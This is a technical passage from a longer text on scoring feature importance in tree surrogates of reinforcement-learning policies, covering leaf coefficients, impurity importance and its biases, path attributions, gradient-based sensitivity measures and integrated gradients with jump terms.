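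The attributions depend on where each feature has its zero. If x1 were measured from −1, its value in the same state would be 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the intercept would fall by 1. The prediction would not change, but the attributions would change from 0.71 and 0.29 to 0.88 and 0.12. In the mirror-image state, x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 1, the left leaf's coefficient of −1 also gives 0.71 and 0.29 before the shift. After the shift, x1 has a value of 0.5 and its attribution changes sign, from 0.71 to −0.71.

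Using deviations from the average state would remove this dependence, but we would have to choose which states to average over. Over all states, x1 and x2 both average zero, which gives the original 0.71 and 0.29. Within the right leaf, x1 averages 0.5. Measured from that average, x1 contributes nothing in the first state, and x2 gets all the attribution.

Dividing by the total hides the size of the effects. At x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 0.01, the attributions are 0.83 and 0.17, although the two features together move the prediction by only 0.012. A reader who saw only the attributions couldn't tell this state from one where the features changed the output a great deal.

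### The splits that led to the leaf

Suppose a Cart Pole tree splits at a cart position of 2. The Q-value of pushing left is 20 higher beyond that point, but otherwise depends only on the pole's angle. Position then has a coefficient of zero in both leaves, so its attribution is zero in every state, even though moving the cart from 1.9 to 2.1 would raise the Q-value by 20 and might change the action.

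Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* that their explanations ignore the splits on the path to the leaf, even though these are clearly important. They also warn against adding the whole path to the explanation, because even a tree that can't be simplified further may contain irrelevant splits.

Their own trees show another problem with scoring the path. To get smaller and more accurate trees, the researchers made the algorithm search for splits first on the vessel's position and heading relative to its berth, then on the nearest obstacle, and last on the vessel's velocities. They chose this order to match the logic of ship guidance systems. A score based on the splits would partly reflect the order, and could rank velocity low because the algorithm considered it last.

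### The docking experiments

Both studies explain a neural policy that steers a simulated ship into a berth in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. The ship has two thrusters that rotate and one that pushes sideways. The policy's five outputs are a force for each thruster and an angle for each of the two that rotate. Its nine inputs describe the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, the ship's velocities, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and whether the ship has hit anything.

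The first study used one tree with 681 leaves and five regressions in each leaf. To get enough data from difficult regions, the researchers let the tree steer the ship and collected more samples from episodes that ended badly. The tree's average errors were between 7.6 and 9.3 percent of each output's range, and it crashed about 3 percent more often than the network. With the fixed order of splitting, the second study reduced the errors to between 1.3 and 2.2 percent with 312 leaves. A tree with 467 leaves and no fixed order had errors between 3.8 and 7.8 percent.

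In the episode that Gjærum and colleagues examine most closely in the first study, the ship's position and heading relative to the berth receive the highest attributions for roughly the first 250 steps. After the ship arrives, at around step 750, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle receive the highest attributions for all five outputs. Gjærum and colleagues support this result by pointing out that these obstacle features and the rate of turn change the most in this phase, while the ship's coordinates hardly change and so cannot be causing the changes in the output.

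The reasoning about causes is sound for a network without memory, but it only weakly supports the formula. The formula multiplies a coefficient by a value and ignores whether the value is changing. The coordinates measure the distance to the berth, so they are close to zero once the ship has arrived, and the formula tends to give them low attributions for that reason alone. If the ship sat motionless 100 metres from the berth, the same coordinates could receive high attributions even though they weren't changing.

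The second study simplifies the attributions into a display for a seafarer watching the ship. It adds up their absolute values over the five outputs and combines the features into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Every output counts equally in this total because the absolute values of its attributions add up to 1. Gjærum and colleagues note that the angle of a thruster has no effect when its force is zero, but the attributions for that angle still make up a fifth of the total.

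### Why use the leaf coefficients at all?

The main practical advantage of these formulas is speed. In the second study, a state goes through at most 12 tests to reach a leaf of the 312-leaf tree, and the attributions then require only one multiplication per feature for each output, followed by a division. The tree can therefore run alongside the network and produce attributions for each action as the ship moves. Methods that repeatedly change the inputs and record the output are slower, and they may test combinations of inputs that never occur at sea.

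*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and linear model trees to the docking policy. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a thesis on a different agent, found that the tree's attributions seemed comparable to SHAP's, which are based on Shapley values. Some agreement is to be expected when the features average close to zero, because a feature's coefficient times its value is then close to its Shapley value in a linear model.

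As long as a change keeps the state in the same leaf, the coefficient af is the exact slope of the tree's output in xf, regardless of where the feature's zero lies. An operator can therefore use af to see how the thrusters would respond to a slightly higher speed. Multiplying af by xf gives the feature's contribution compared with a value of zero. In the docking task, that comparison often makes sense, because zero means being at the berth for the coordinates and being at rest for the velocities. It makes less sense for the distance to an obstacle, where zero means a collision.

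These formulas require leaves with nonzero slopes. Gjærum and colleagues note that if a leaf predicts a constant, every contribution is zero and the tree gives no explanation for that region. Strictly, their formula then divides zero by zero. The weight factor in the influence formula has the same problem when all the weights at a node are zero, leaving only the variance reduction from the splits.

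## What can be scored when every leaf predicts a constant?

A tree with constant leaves computes a step function, so its slope in every feature is zero inside each leaf. The output changes only at the thresholds, where the slope is undefined. Coefficients and gradients therefore give no information, and scores have to use the thresholds instead. Each threshold belongs to a known feature, and the recorded outputs on its two sides usually have different averages. The standard scores count each feature's splits, add up the variance those splits remove, or track how the average output changes along the path to a leaf.

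Like the variance reductions in the previous section, none of these scores depends on a feature's units or zero point.

### Counting splits and adding up variance

The simplest score is the split count:

split count of f = number of splits in the tree that use f

Counting the splits on each feature gives a split at the root the same credit as one that separates the last ten records. It also favours features that a tree can split on repeatedly. In LunarLander, a leg-contact flag has only two values, so no path to a leaf can split on it more than once. The same tree may split on the lander's height many times to approximate a gradual change in Q-value.

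Written out as a formula, the impurity importance (MDI) from the previous section is:

importance of f = sum over splits on f of (n_t/n) × (variance at node t − average variance of its children)

Here n_t is the number of records at the node, n is the total, and the average counts each child in proportion to its records. Klusowski and Tian (2020), in *Nonparametric Variable Screening with Optimal Decision Stumps*, use an equivalent form of the second bracket that is easier to calculate by hand:

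variance reduction = pL·pR·(mean on the left − mean on the right)²

where pL and pR are the shares of the node's records that go left and right. A split scores highly if it separates very different averages and leaves plenty of records on both sides.

When a tree outputs actions instead of Q-values, software often replaces the variance with the Gini index, which measures how mixed the actions at a node are. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the Gini index equals the total variance when each action is coded as its own column of zeros and ones. The arithmetic below therefore applies to both kinds of tree.

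### A feature can be missing because the tree is small

Linear regression gave x1 a score of zero in y = x1² + 0.2·x2. A tree with constant leaves does much better:

| Leaves | Latest split | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x1 at 0.71 | 0.028 | 0 | 27% |
| 3 | x1 at −0.71 | 0.067 | 0 | 66% |
| 4 | x2 at 0, between the two cuts | 0.067 | 0.007 | 73% |

The best second cut is −0.65, as in the previous section. This example uses −0.71 instead to stay symmetrical, which changes the scores by less than 0.001.

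The two cuts on x1 separate a middle region, with 71 percent of the records and an average x1² of 0.17, from two outer regions with an average of 0.74. Together they reduce the variance by 0.71 × 0.29 × 0.57², or 0.067. The cut on x2 divides the middle region into two parts whose averages differ by 0.2, which reduces the variance in that region by 0.01. Multiplying by the region's share of the records gives an overall reduction of 0.007.

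With four leaves, x1 gets 90 percent of the total importance and x2 gets 10 percent, close to the correct shares of 87 and 13. With three leaves, x2 gets none. Pruning a surrogate to make it readable can therefore change whether a feature appears to matter, even though the network is the same.

Larger trees remove this problem for some functions. Klusowski and Tian cite a proof that, when the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, the importances in a sufficiently deep tree converge to sensible quantities such as the variance of each function. In the example, these variances are 0.089 and 0.013.

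Klusowski and Tian also study a score that does not depend on tree size. They find the best single split on each feature over all the records and rank the features by how much that split reduces variance. In the example, x1 scores 0.028 and x2 scores 0.010. They show that ranking features by the correlation between the output and the best-fitting step function gives the same order. For x1 that correlation is 0.52, while the correlation with a straight line is 0. A single split still misses pure interactions such as y = x1·x2, where any cut on either feature leaves an average of zero on both sides.

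### Following the path to a leaf

Split counts and impurity importance describe the whole tree. For one prediction, Ando Saabas proposed an attribution in a blog post, *Why model interpretation?* It uses the average output at every node on the path from the root to the leaf:

contribution of f = sum over splits on f along the path of (mean at the next node − mean at this node)

The contributions and the mean at the root add up to the prediction.

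This attribution includes the effects of splits, which leaf coefficients do not measure. In the earlier Cart Pole example, the Q-value of pushing left was 20 higher beyond a cart position of 2. Suppose a tree with constant leaves first splits at that position, 5 percent of the records lie beyond it, and the pole's angle varies in the same way on both sides. Position then adds 19 to the prediction beyond the threshold and subtracts 1 everywhere else.

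Its impurity importance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 20², which is also 19, but in squared units. If a better policy reached that region in only 0.5 percent of states, the contribution there would rise to 19.9 and the importance would fall to about 2.

Saabas compares the result with linear regression because in both, a prediction is a sum of contributions. But in a tree, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, because they help determine the path. A reader of the post compared two houses that differed only in living area and found that the number of rooms contributed −96 to one predicted price and −44 to the other. Saabas explained that changing the feature at the root can send a record into a branch with completely different splits.

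### The order of the splits

Suppose y = x1 AND x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Swapping the two features changes nothing.

If a tree splits on x1 first, it separates records with an average of 0 from records with an average of 1/2. This reduces the variance by 1/2 × 1/2 × (1/2)², or 1/16. The tree then splits the records with x1 = 1 on x2, which separates 0 from 1. This reduces the variance at that node by 1/4, and the node holds half the records, so x2 scores 1/8. The feature at the root gets 1/3 of the total importance and the lower one gets 2/3.

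A tree that splits on x2 first makes the same predictions but reverses the ranking. Both features reduce the variance equally at the root, so which one scores higher depends on a chance imbalance in the records or on how the software breaks ties.

Each feature has a first-order Sobol index of 1/3 and a total effect of 2/3, and the extra third comes from the interaction. The root feature gets only its first-order index, while the lower feature gets its total effect. LMG would average over both orders of the features, but a tree contains only one order.

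The path attribution has the same problem. When both features are 1, the average goes from 1/4 at the root to 1/2 and then to 1, so the root feature contributes 1/4 and the lower one 1/2. With exclusive or, where the output is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, the average stays at 1/2 after the first split, so the whole change is attributed to the lower feature. Saabas uses exclusive or in a follow-up post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016), to illustrate that a sum of separate contributions cannot capture interactions.

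Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which making a feature more influential lowers its score. Model A predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to the risk whenever the patient has a cough. Model A splits on fever first and Model B on cough first, and both trees then split on the other symptom on each side. With equal numbers of patients in every leaf, the scores are:

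| Score | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Impurity importance | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Path attribution, both symptoms present | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Cough has a larger effect in Model B than in Model A, and a larger effect than fever within Model B. Yet all three scores for cough are lower in Model B than in Model A, and lower than those for fever within Model B.

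Lundberg and colleagues also showed Model A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise from the average risk of 20 to the predicted 80. The most common answer was an equal division. Fewer people gave more to the first split, and fewer still gave more to the second, as the path attribution does. The study measures what people find natural, which is relevant if they will read the scores, but it can't establish which division is correct.

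In Cart Pole, the pole's angle and angular velocity interact, so their ranking can depend on which one the tree happens to use first.

### Impurity importance is an R²

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues show in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that impurity importance has the same mathematical basis as regression coefficients. They start from a result that they credit to a paper by Klusowski and Tian.

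When every leaf predicts the average of its records, the tree makes exactly the same predictions as an ordinary linear regression of the outputs that replaces the original features with one column for every split. If a split sends nL records left and nR right, its column contains −√(nR/nL) for the records on the left, √(nL/nR) for those on the right, and 0 for records that never reach the node.

For the AND tree with x1 at the root and one record for each input, the columns are:

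| x1 | x2 | y | Column for the x1 split | Column for the x2 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The regression is

prediction = 1/4 + 1/4·(x1 column) + 1/2·(x2 column)

and the last two terms are the path attributions.

Each split's column averages zero, and no two columns are correlated. If two splits lie in separate branches, no record has a nonzero entry in both columns. If one split lies below another, the lower split's entries sum to zero over a group of records for which the higher split's column is constant. Both properties hold on the records used to build the tree, even when the original features are correlated.

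The squared coefficients therefore divide the explained variance exactly, as they do in a linear model with independent inputs. The first column has a variance of 1 and contributes (1/4)² × 1, or 1/16. The second has a variance of 1/2 and contributes (1/2)² × 1/2, or 1/8. These are the two impurity importances. In general,

importance of f / Var(y) = R² of a regression on the columns for f alone

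Li and colleagues derive a related formula, in which the importance of f is its path contribution times the output, averaged over the records. The contributions average zero on the records used to build the tree, so on those records the importance equals the covariance between f's contribution and the output.

Importance can still be measured as a share of variance when leaves are constant, provided the split columns replace the raw features. But the tree-building algorithm uses the outputs to choose those columns, and the R² then measures how well the columns fit the same outputs.

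### Credit for accidental patterns

A split that fits noise in the data still reduces the variance, so its feature gains importance that no later split can remove. Li and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where no feature is related to the output and the tree grows until every leaf is pure, the importances add up to the entire variance of the output.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate the error for a tree whose splits someone has fixed in advance:

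expected importance of f = importance without noise + σ² × (number of splits on f)/n

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. Features with more splits therefore get a larger undeserved bonus. When the same records also determine the splits, they expect the error to be worse.

The Q-values of a fully trained network contain no noise, so σ² is zero for many surrogates. Noise can enter if the records come from a network that was still learning, or if they include actions that the policy chose at random. Even without noise, small nodes contain patterns that arise by chance. If a node has only ten records, some threshold on an irrelevant feature will probably separate higher Q-values from lower ones.

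Li and colleagues prove that the expected total importance of irrelevant features is at most proportional to

d·log(n·p)/m

where d is the depth of the tree, p the number of features and m the smallest number of records allowed in a leaf. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of the relevant ones. They expect the total to be very small when m is larger than about √n. In a balanced tree, this means using only the upper half of the levels to calculate importance. For 100,000 records, √n is 316. The deeper trees in the multi-agent study, with about 4,200 splits, could have had no more than about 24 records per leaf on average if they used that many records.

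When a tree splits on an irrelevant feature by accident, giving that feature credit is misleading only if the score is meant to describe the network. The tree's own output does depend on the feature, so an agent controlled by the tree could behave differently because of it.

### Features with many values and features that move together

A feature with two values has one possible threshold. A feature with 20 ordered values has 19, and a continuous feature can have one between every pair of neighbouring records. More thresholds mean more chances to find an accidental pattern.

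Li and colleagues tested this with 200 records and five features. One feature was continuous, one had two values, and the others had 4, 10 and 20. Only the two-valued feature affected the output, which was 1 with probability 1/3 or 2/3 depending on that feature's value. They fitted a random forest, a collection of trees each fitted to a random resample of the records, and varied the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50 records. The importance of the four irrelevant features dropped sharply as the leaves grew larger. In a similar experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, impurity importance was the only method tested that failed to identify the relevant feature.

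This bias could affect policies that combine continuous measurements with yes-or-no features, such as leg contact in LunarLander or the docking policy's record of whether the ship has hit anything. Cart Pole and Mountain Car have only continuous features, so no feature gets a comparable advantage from having more possible thresholds.

Correlated features cause a different error because the tree can use any of them for the same split. Suppose the records for y = x1² + 0.2·x2 also contained a copy of x1. The tree could cut x1 at 0.71 and the copy at −0.71. Then x1 would score 0.028 and the copy 0.039, although the columns are identical. If the tree used x1 for both cuts, the copy would score zero.

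Agarwal and colleagues simulated a larger case with 250 records and 100 features, of which six affected the output. Those six belonged to a group of 50 features with pairwise correlations between 0.5 and 0.99, while the other 50 features were independent. As the correlation rose, the trees split less often on features in the group and more often on the independent ones. When the signal made up only 10 percent of the output's variance and the correlation was high, impurity importance ranked the independent, irrelevant features above the six that mattered.

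### Scoring the splits on new records

The natural correction is to build the tree with one set of records and score its splits with another. In a random forest, the second set can be each tree's out-of-bag records, which were not used to build it. A single surrogate tree usually has none, but researchers can run the network to collect new states.

Recomputing the variance reductions on new records does not solve the problem. Splitting a group in two almost always reduces the variance within its parts, even when the difference is accidental, so the scores remain positive. Li and colleagues instead keep the path contributions from the original tree and multiply them by the outputs of the out-of-bag records:

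debiased importance of f = average over new records of (path contribution of f × output)

If a split fitted a chance pattern in the training data, its contributions have no consistent relation to the new outputs, so the positive and negative products tend to cancel.

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues created 1,000 records with 50 features, where the first feature had two possible values, the second had three, and so on. They chose five relevant features from the first ten, which is the hardest case for impurity importance. They also used measurements from 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, with artificial outputs so that they knew which features were relevant. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

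| Features | Output | Smallest leaf | Impurity importance | Debiased importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Category | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Artificial | Number | 1 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Artificial | Category | 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Artificial | Number | 100 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Fruit fly | Category | 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Fruit fly | Number | 1 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

With deep trees and artificial features, impurity importance scored 0.12, far worse than guessing, because the irrelevant features had more distinct values than the relevant ones. Recomputing the variance reductions on out-of-bag records raised the score only to 0.18. The debiased score was 0.52, barely better than guessing, but the noise in the numerical outputs had 100 times the variance of the signal. Q-values from a trained network are a much easier target.

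### MDI+ and Local MDI+

A tree can only approximate smooth effects with steps, and new records do not fix this. MDI+, which Agarwal and colleagues propose, adds each feature's raw values to its split columns before fitting the regression. It also shrinks the coefficients with a penalty, which limits the credit for accidental splits. To score a feature, MDI+ sets all other features' columns to their averages, predicts each record with coefficients fitted without that record, and compares the predictions with the outputs.

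In the four-leaf tree for y = x1² + 0.2·x2, the ordinary R² of x2 is 0.07. With unlimited data and no penalty, adding the raw values raises it to 0.13, which is exactly x2's share of the variance. The R² of x1 stays at 0.66, below its share of 0.87, because adding a straight line doesn't improve the fit to a symmetrical curve.

In simulations with known relevant features, MDI+ often separated relevant from irrelevant features more than 10 percent better than the next-best method. It also kept the six relevant features ranked first in the correlation experiment. In a study of 24 cancer drugs, Agarwal and colleagues split the data in 32 ways and recorded the top ten genes for each split. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in the top ten across splits. The debiased importance of Li and colleagues was much less stable, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to its use of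 fewer records. Someone who can generate new states from a network can largely avoid this shortage of records.

In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) turn the same regression into an attribution for each record by multiplying each feature's columns by their coefficients and adding the results. They tested it on 12 datasets by keeping only each record's highest-scoring features, replacing the rest with their averages and training a new forest. When they kept 10 percent of the features, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 among four methods (1 is best), followed by LIME at 2.17 and TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate Shapley values for trees, at 2.83. This test measures how well the selected features predict the output, so a method can do well without describing how a particular tree reaches its predictions.

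MDI+ and Local MDI+ compute feature importance from a new regression with extra columns and different coefficients, rather than from the tree that imitates the policy. Their scores may reflect the network's behaviour more closely, but they no longer describe exactly what the surrogate computes. Local MDI+ also multiplies a coefficient by the feature's raw value, so its attribution depends on the feature's zero point unless the software centres the values first.

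Both methods still rely on the tree to select the features. MDI+ adds a feature's raw values only if the tree splits on that feature at least once, and Liang and colleagues set a feature's attribution to zero if the tree never splits on it. In a forest of 100 trees, at least one tree will usually split on a useful feature. A policy surrogate is often a single tree, which can miss one. Neither method would recover x2 from the three-leaf tree in the example.

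## What replaces the coefficient when leaves or splits are nonlinear?

In a linear leaf, each weight is the slope of the output in one feature, and it is the same everywhere in the leaf. A curved leaf also has slopes, but they change from state to state. Take a leaf that holds a quadratic polynomial in two features:

prediction = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w11·x1² + w22·x2² + w12·x1·x2

The slope in x1 is w1 + 2·w11·x1 + w12·x2. It depends on three weights and generally varies with the state, equaling w1 when both features are zero. The weight vector is therefore replaced by the gradient, which is the list of slopes at one particular state.

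None of the weights in a leaf's neural network is the effect of a single input, so software has to compute the gradient. The same is true of kernel leaves, which predict by comparing a state with the training records. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree with such leaves. Each leaf has one weight per training record and learns a matrix that rescales the features before the comparison, but the matrix entries are not slopes of the output.

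Some leaves contain a linear function but have a nonlinear output. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) trains tree policies whose leaves pass a linear function through tanh to keep the action between −1 and 1. When the linear function equals 3, the action is 0.995, and its slope with respect to each feature is only about 1 percent of the printed coefficient.

Oblique splits also have weights, but these give the direction of a boundary, not the size of any change in the output. A soft tree replaces each hard test with a gradual transition and outputs a blend of all its leaves, so its slopes come partly from the leaves and partly from how the blend changes with the input.

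### The average squared gradient

The gradient of y = x1² + 0.2·x2 is 2·x1 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. It describes the effect of a small change in a given state, but an importance has to cover all states. If we average the gradient over states, the slopes in x1 cancel to zero, just as they did in the linear regression. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents this. The average of (2·x1)² is 4/3 and the average of 0.2² is 0.04, so x1 gets 97 percent of the total and x2 gets 3 percent.

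The variance shares were 87 and 13 percent. Both pairs are correct. If a faulty sensor added small random errors of equal size to both features, the errors in x1 would cause 97 percent of the resulting variance in y. The variance shares are instead based on the features' natural variation over the recorded states.

Squared gradients depend on units. Multiplying each by the variance of its feature and dividing by the variance of the output removes the units, and in a linear model it gives the squared standardised coefficient.

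Sensitivity analysts call the average squared gradient a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, or DGSM. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, it generally takes much less computing time than Sobol indices. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, prove a link between the two for a broad class of independent inputs:

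total effect of f ≤ C × (average squared gradient in f) / Var(y)

The constant C depends on the distribution of the feature. For a feature uniform on [−1, 1], C is 4/π², or about 0.41. The bound for x2 is then 0.16, close to its true total effect of 0.13. The bound for x1 is 5.3, which is uninformative because no total effect can exceed 1. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) warns that these bounds may be too large, and that some heavy-tailed distributions have no valid constant.

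A low bound is therefore good evidence that a feature hardly matters, but a high bound is not evidence that it matters. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) treats the measure as a way to screen out features, not to rank them. For example, in the function y = x1 + 0.1·sin(20·x2), the sine term is small but oscillates quickly. It accounts for 1.5 percent of the variance, yet the average squared gradient with respect to x2 is 2.04, about twice that for x1.

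*Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) gives a formula that explains the reversal. The formula treats a function as a sum of basic waves. The variance is the sum of the waves' squared sizes, and the average squared gradient is the same sum with each term multiplied by a factor that grows with the wave's frequency. For a uniform feature, doubling the frequency quadruples the factor.

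Measuring importance by the average squared gradient causes a problem for surrogates, because a tree can match a network's outputs closely without matching its slopes. The true average squared gradient in x1 is 4/3, but the earlier tree with two linear leaves, split at x1 = 0, gives 1. A tree with constant leaves gives 0, even if it has a million leaves and almost no error.

### Gradients as a way to choose splits

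Beaglehole and colleagues use squared gradients to build the tree as well as to score it. They compute a matrix, the average gradient outer product, from the gradients at n records:

AGOP = (1/n) × sum over records of (gradient) × (gradient)ᵀ

The diagonal of the average gradient outer product matrix contains the average squared gradient for each feature. The matrix's top eigenvector is the combination of features along which the output changes most steeply on average. To split a group of records, the algorithm fits a kernel model to a sample of them, finds this direction, and divides the group at the median along that direction.

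For y = x1² + 0.2·x2, the top direction is x1, and its median is 0. So if the kernel model has learned the function well, xRFM first splits at x1 = 0, a cut that the variance rule of an LMUT cannot find.

Beaglehole and colleagues also tested a function that depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. xRFM split on x0 and then identified the right three features in each leaf. A single kernel model without a tree listed all seven features together. But x0 has no effect within either half, so a correct leaf gives it a score of zero, and a reader who looks only at the leaf scores will miss that x0 determines which leaf applies.

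xRFM had the lowest errors of 32 methods on 100 regression datasets, none of which involved imitating a policy. For large datasets, its leaves typically hold up to 60,000 records. The 150,000 Mountain Car records of Liu and colleagues would fill only four of them, so nearly all of the behaviour would lie inside the curved leaves.

### Integrated gradients

For a single prediction, the slope at the state can be misleading. At x1 = 1, x2 = 1, multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives 2 and 0.2, which add up to 2.2, although y is only 1.2. The sum is too large because the slope of x1² is smaller than 2 until x1 reaches 1.

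Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, use the average slope over the whole way from a baseline b to the state x:

attribution of f = (xf − bf) × (average slope in xf along the straight line from b to x)

From a baseline of zero, the average slope in x1 is 1, so the attributions are 1 and 0.2. They add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness, which holds for any function that is smooth enough along the line. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the attribution is the coefficient times the deviation from the baseline.

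*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that many attribution methods are closely tied to the linear case. It considers methods that are complete, give a sum of functions the sum of their attributions, and give zero to unused features. If such a method also meets a continuity condition, each feature's attribution equals the slope times the feature's deviation from the baseline, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder grows with the function's curvature, so these methods can disagree only where the function is curved.

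The baseline still matters. If it is x1 = −1, x2 = 0, the attribution of x1 in the same state is 0, because x1² is equal in the baseline and the state. When features interact, each feature's attribution also depends on the baselines of the others. Sarpong and Commey use the example y = x1·x2 in the state where both features are 1. A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of 1/2, but a baseline of (1, 0) gives x2 the full attribution of 1, since only x2 changes.

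The straight-line path is also a choice. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove that the path makes no difference when the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The path does matter for x1·x2. If both features start from zero, raising x1 and then x2 changes the output only during the second step, so x2 gets all the credit.

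### Adding the jumps

Now consider a function with a step in it:

y = 1[x1 > 0] + 0.2·x2

The first term is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.25, against 0.013 for the second term, so x1 accounts for 95 percent of the variance. But the slope in x1 is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, as in a tree with constant leaves. The local gradient, the average squared gradient and integrated gradients therefore all assign all the importance to x2.

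The upper bound on the total effect also fails here, because it is zero for x1 when the true total effect is 0.95. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* states that the function must have a gradient whose square has a finite average, and the step does not meet this condition because it has a jump. Using this bound to screen the features of a constant-leaf tree would discard them all.

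Completeness reveals the gap. Between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), y rises by 1.4, but integrated gradients account for only 0.4. The missing 1 is the jump. For a function with slopes and steps, the full change along a line is

y(x) − y(b) = sum over features of (xf − bf) × (average slope in xf) + sum over jumps of (value just after − value just before)

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, turn this into an attribution by crediting each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses. They justify the rule by replacing the step with steeper and steeper ramps. Each ramp rises only in the direction of the feature being tested, so integrated gradients credit that feature with the whole rise, however steep the ramp is. Other kinds of ramp would divide the credit differently. Merrill and colleagues therefore add several axioms, including one that the function's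 values away from the line must not affect the result, and prove that only their method satisfies them all.

This suits linear model trees, which have slopes inside the leaves and jumps between them. The jumps can be large even when the network's output is smooth. In the LMUT for y = x1² + 0.2·x2 with a single split at 0.71, raising x1 from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by 0.76. The slopes in the two leaves contribute −0.21 and 0.50, so integrated gradients alone would give x1 only 0.29. The jump contributes the other 0.47.

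Ward and colleagues describe an efficient way to find the jumps in a tree. The algorithm starts at the root with the whole line from the baseline to the state. If both ends fall on the same side of the split, it passes the line down that side. If not, it cuts the line at the threshold and passes each piece down its own side. When every piece has reached a leaf, the algorithm has an ordered list of the leaves that the line passes through and the features that separate them. At worst, it visits every leaf once.

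The order of the tree's splits doesn't affect the Shapley values. Suppose y is 1 when x1 and x2 are both positive and 0 otherwise, and the state is (1, 1). Each feature's Shapley value is 3/8 when averaged over baselines with each feature drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], whichever feature is at the root. Saabas's path attribution gives a larger attribution to the lower feature in the same tree.

But the state's position within its leaf does affect the attributions. At the state (0.1, 1), which has the same prediction, they are 0.49 and 0.26. Lines to this state usually cross the x1 threshold last, and only the last crossing changes the output.

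When a model is a sum of separate functions of independent features, the mean square of each feature's attribution, averaged over baselines, equals that feature's contribution to the variance of the output. For y = 1[x1 > 0] + 0.2·x2, the averaged attribution of x1 is 0.5 or −0.5, and that of x2 is 0.2·x2. Their mean squares, and so their contributions to the variance, are 0.25 and 0.013.

A line can also cross two thresholds at the same point. Merrill and colleagues then divide the jump with Shapley weights, using the function's values in all the regions that meet there. Ward and colleagues' basic algorithm omits these crossings because the number of regions doubles with each threshold involved.

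The experiments in both papers test prediction, not control. In one experiment, Merrill and colleagues added a third feature to a two-feature classification problem and made it pure noise, a mixture of noise and the correct answer, or the answer itself. Their method gave the added feature none, some and all of the credit, respectively. This shows that the method avoids gross errors, but most reasonable methods would probably pass this test.

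### Dividing an oblique split

The uniqueness proof covers only splits on one feature. An oblique split tests several features together, so the jump belongs to all of them. The ramp argument still suggests a way to divide it. If the output rises only in the direction of the split's weights, integrated gradients give feature f this share of the jump:

share of f = wf·(xf − bf) / (w1·(x1 − b1) + w2·(x2 − b2) + …)

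*CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a simple rule for Cart Pole, which is to push right if 3·angle + angular velocity is positive. Suppose the angle goes from −0.05 to 0.05 and the angular velocity from −0.1 to 0.5. The change in angle raises the weighted sum by 0.3, and the change in angular velocity raises it by 0.6. The angle therefore accounts for a third of the increase and the angular velocity for two thirds, although the angle has three times the weight. These shares don't depend on units, but a feature's share is negative if it moves the sum in the opposite direction to the total change.

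### Reading weights off a soft tree

A soft split sends a state to one side with a probability

s = σ(k·(w·x − c))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, c is the threshold and k is the sharpness. As k grows, the split approaches a hard one. With one split and two constant leaves, A on the side where the sum is high and B on the other, the prediction is A·s + B·(1 − s), and

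slope in f = (A − B) × k·s·(1 − s) × wf

Integrated gradients require no jump term on a soft tree, because its output has no jumps. Average squared gradients are less useful. If we soften the step in y = 1[x1 > 0] + 0.2·x2, the average squared gradient in x1 is about k/12, where k is the sharpness of the split. It is 0.83 at k = 10 and 8.3 at k = 100, and it grows without limit as k increases, yet it is zero for the hard split.

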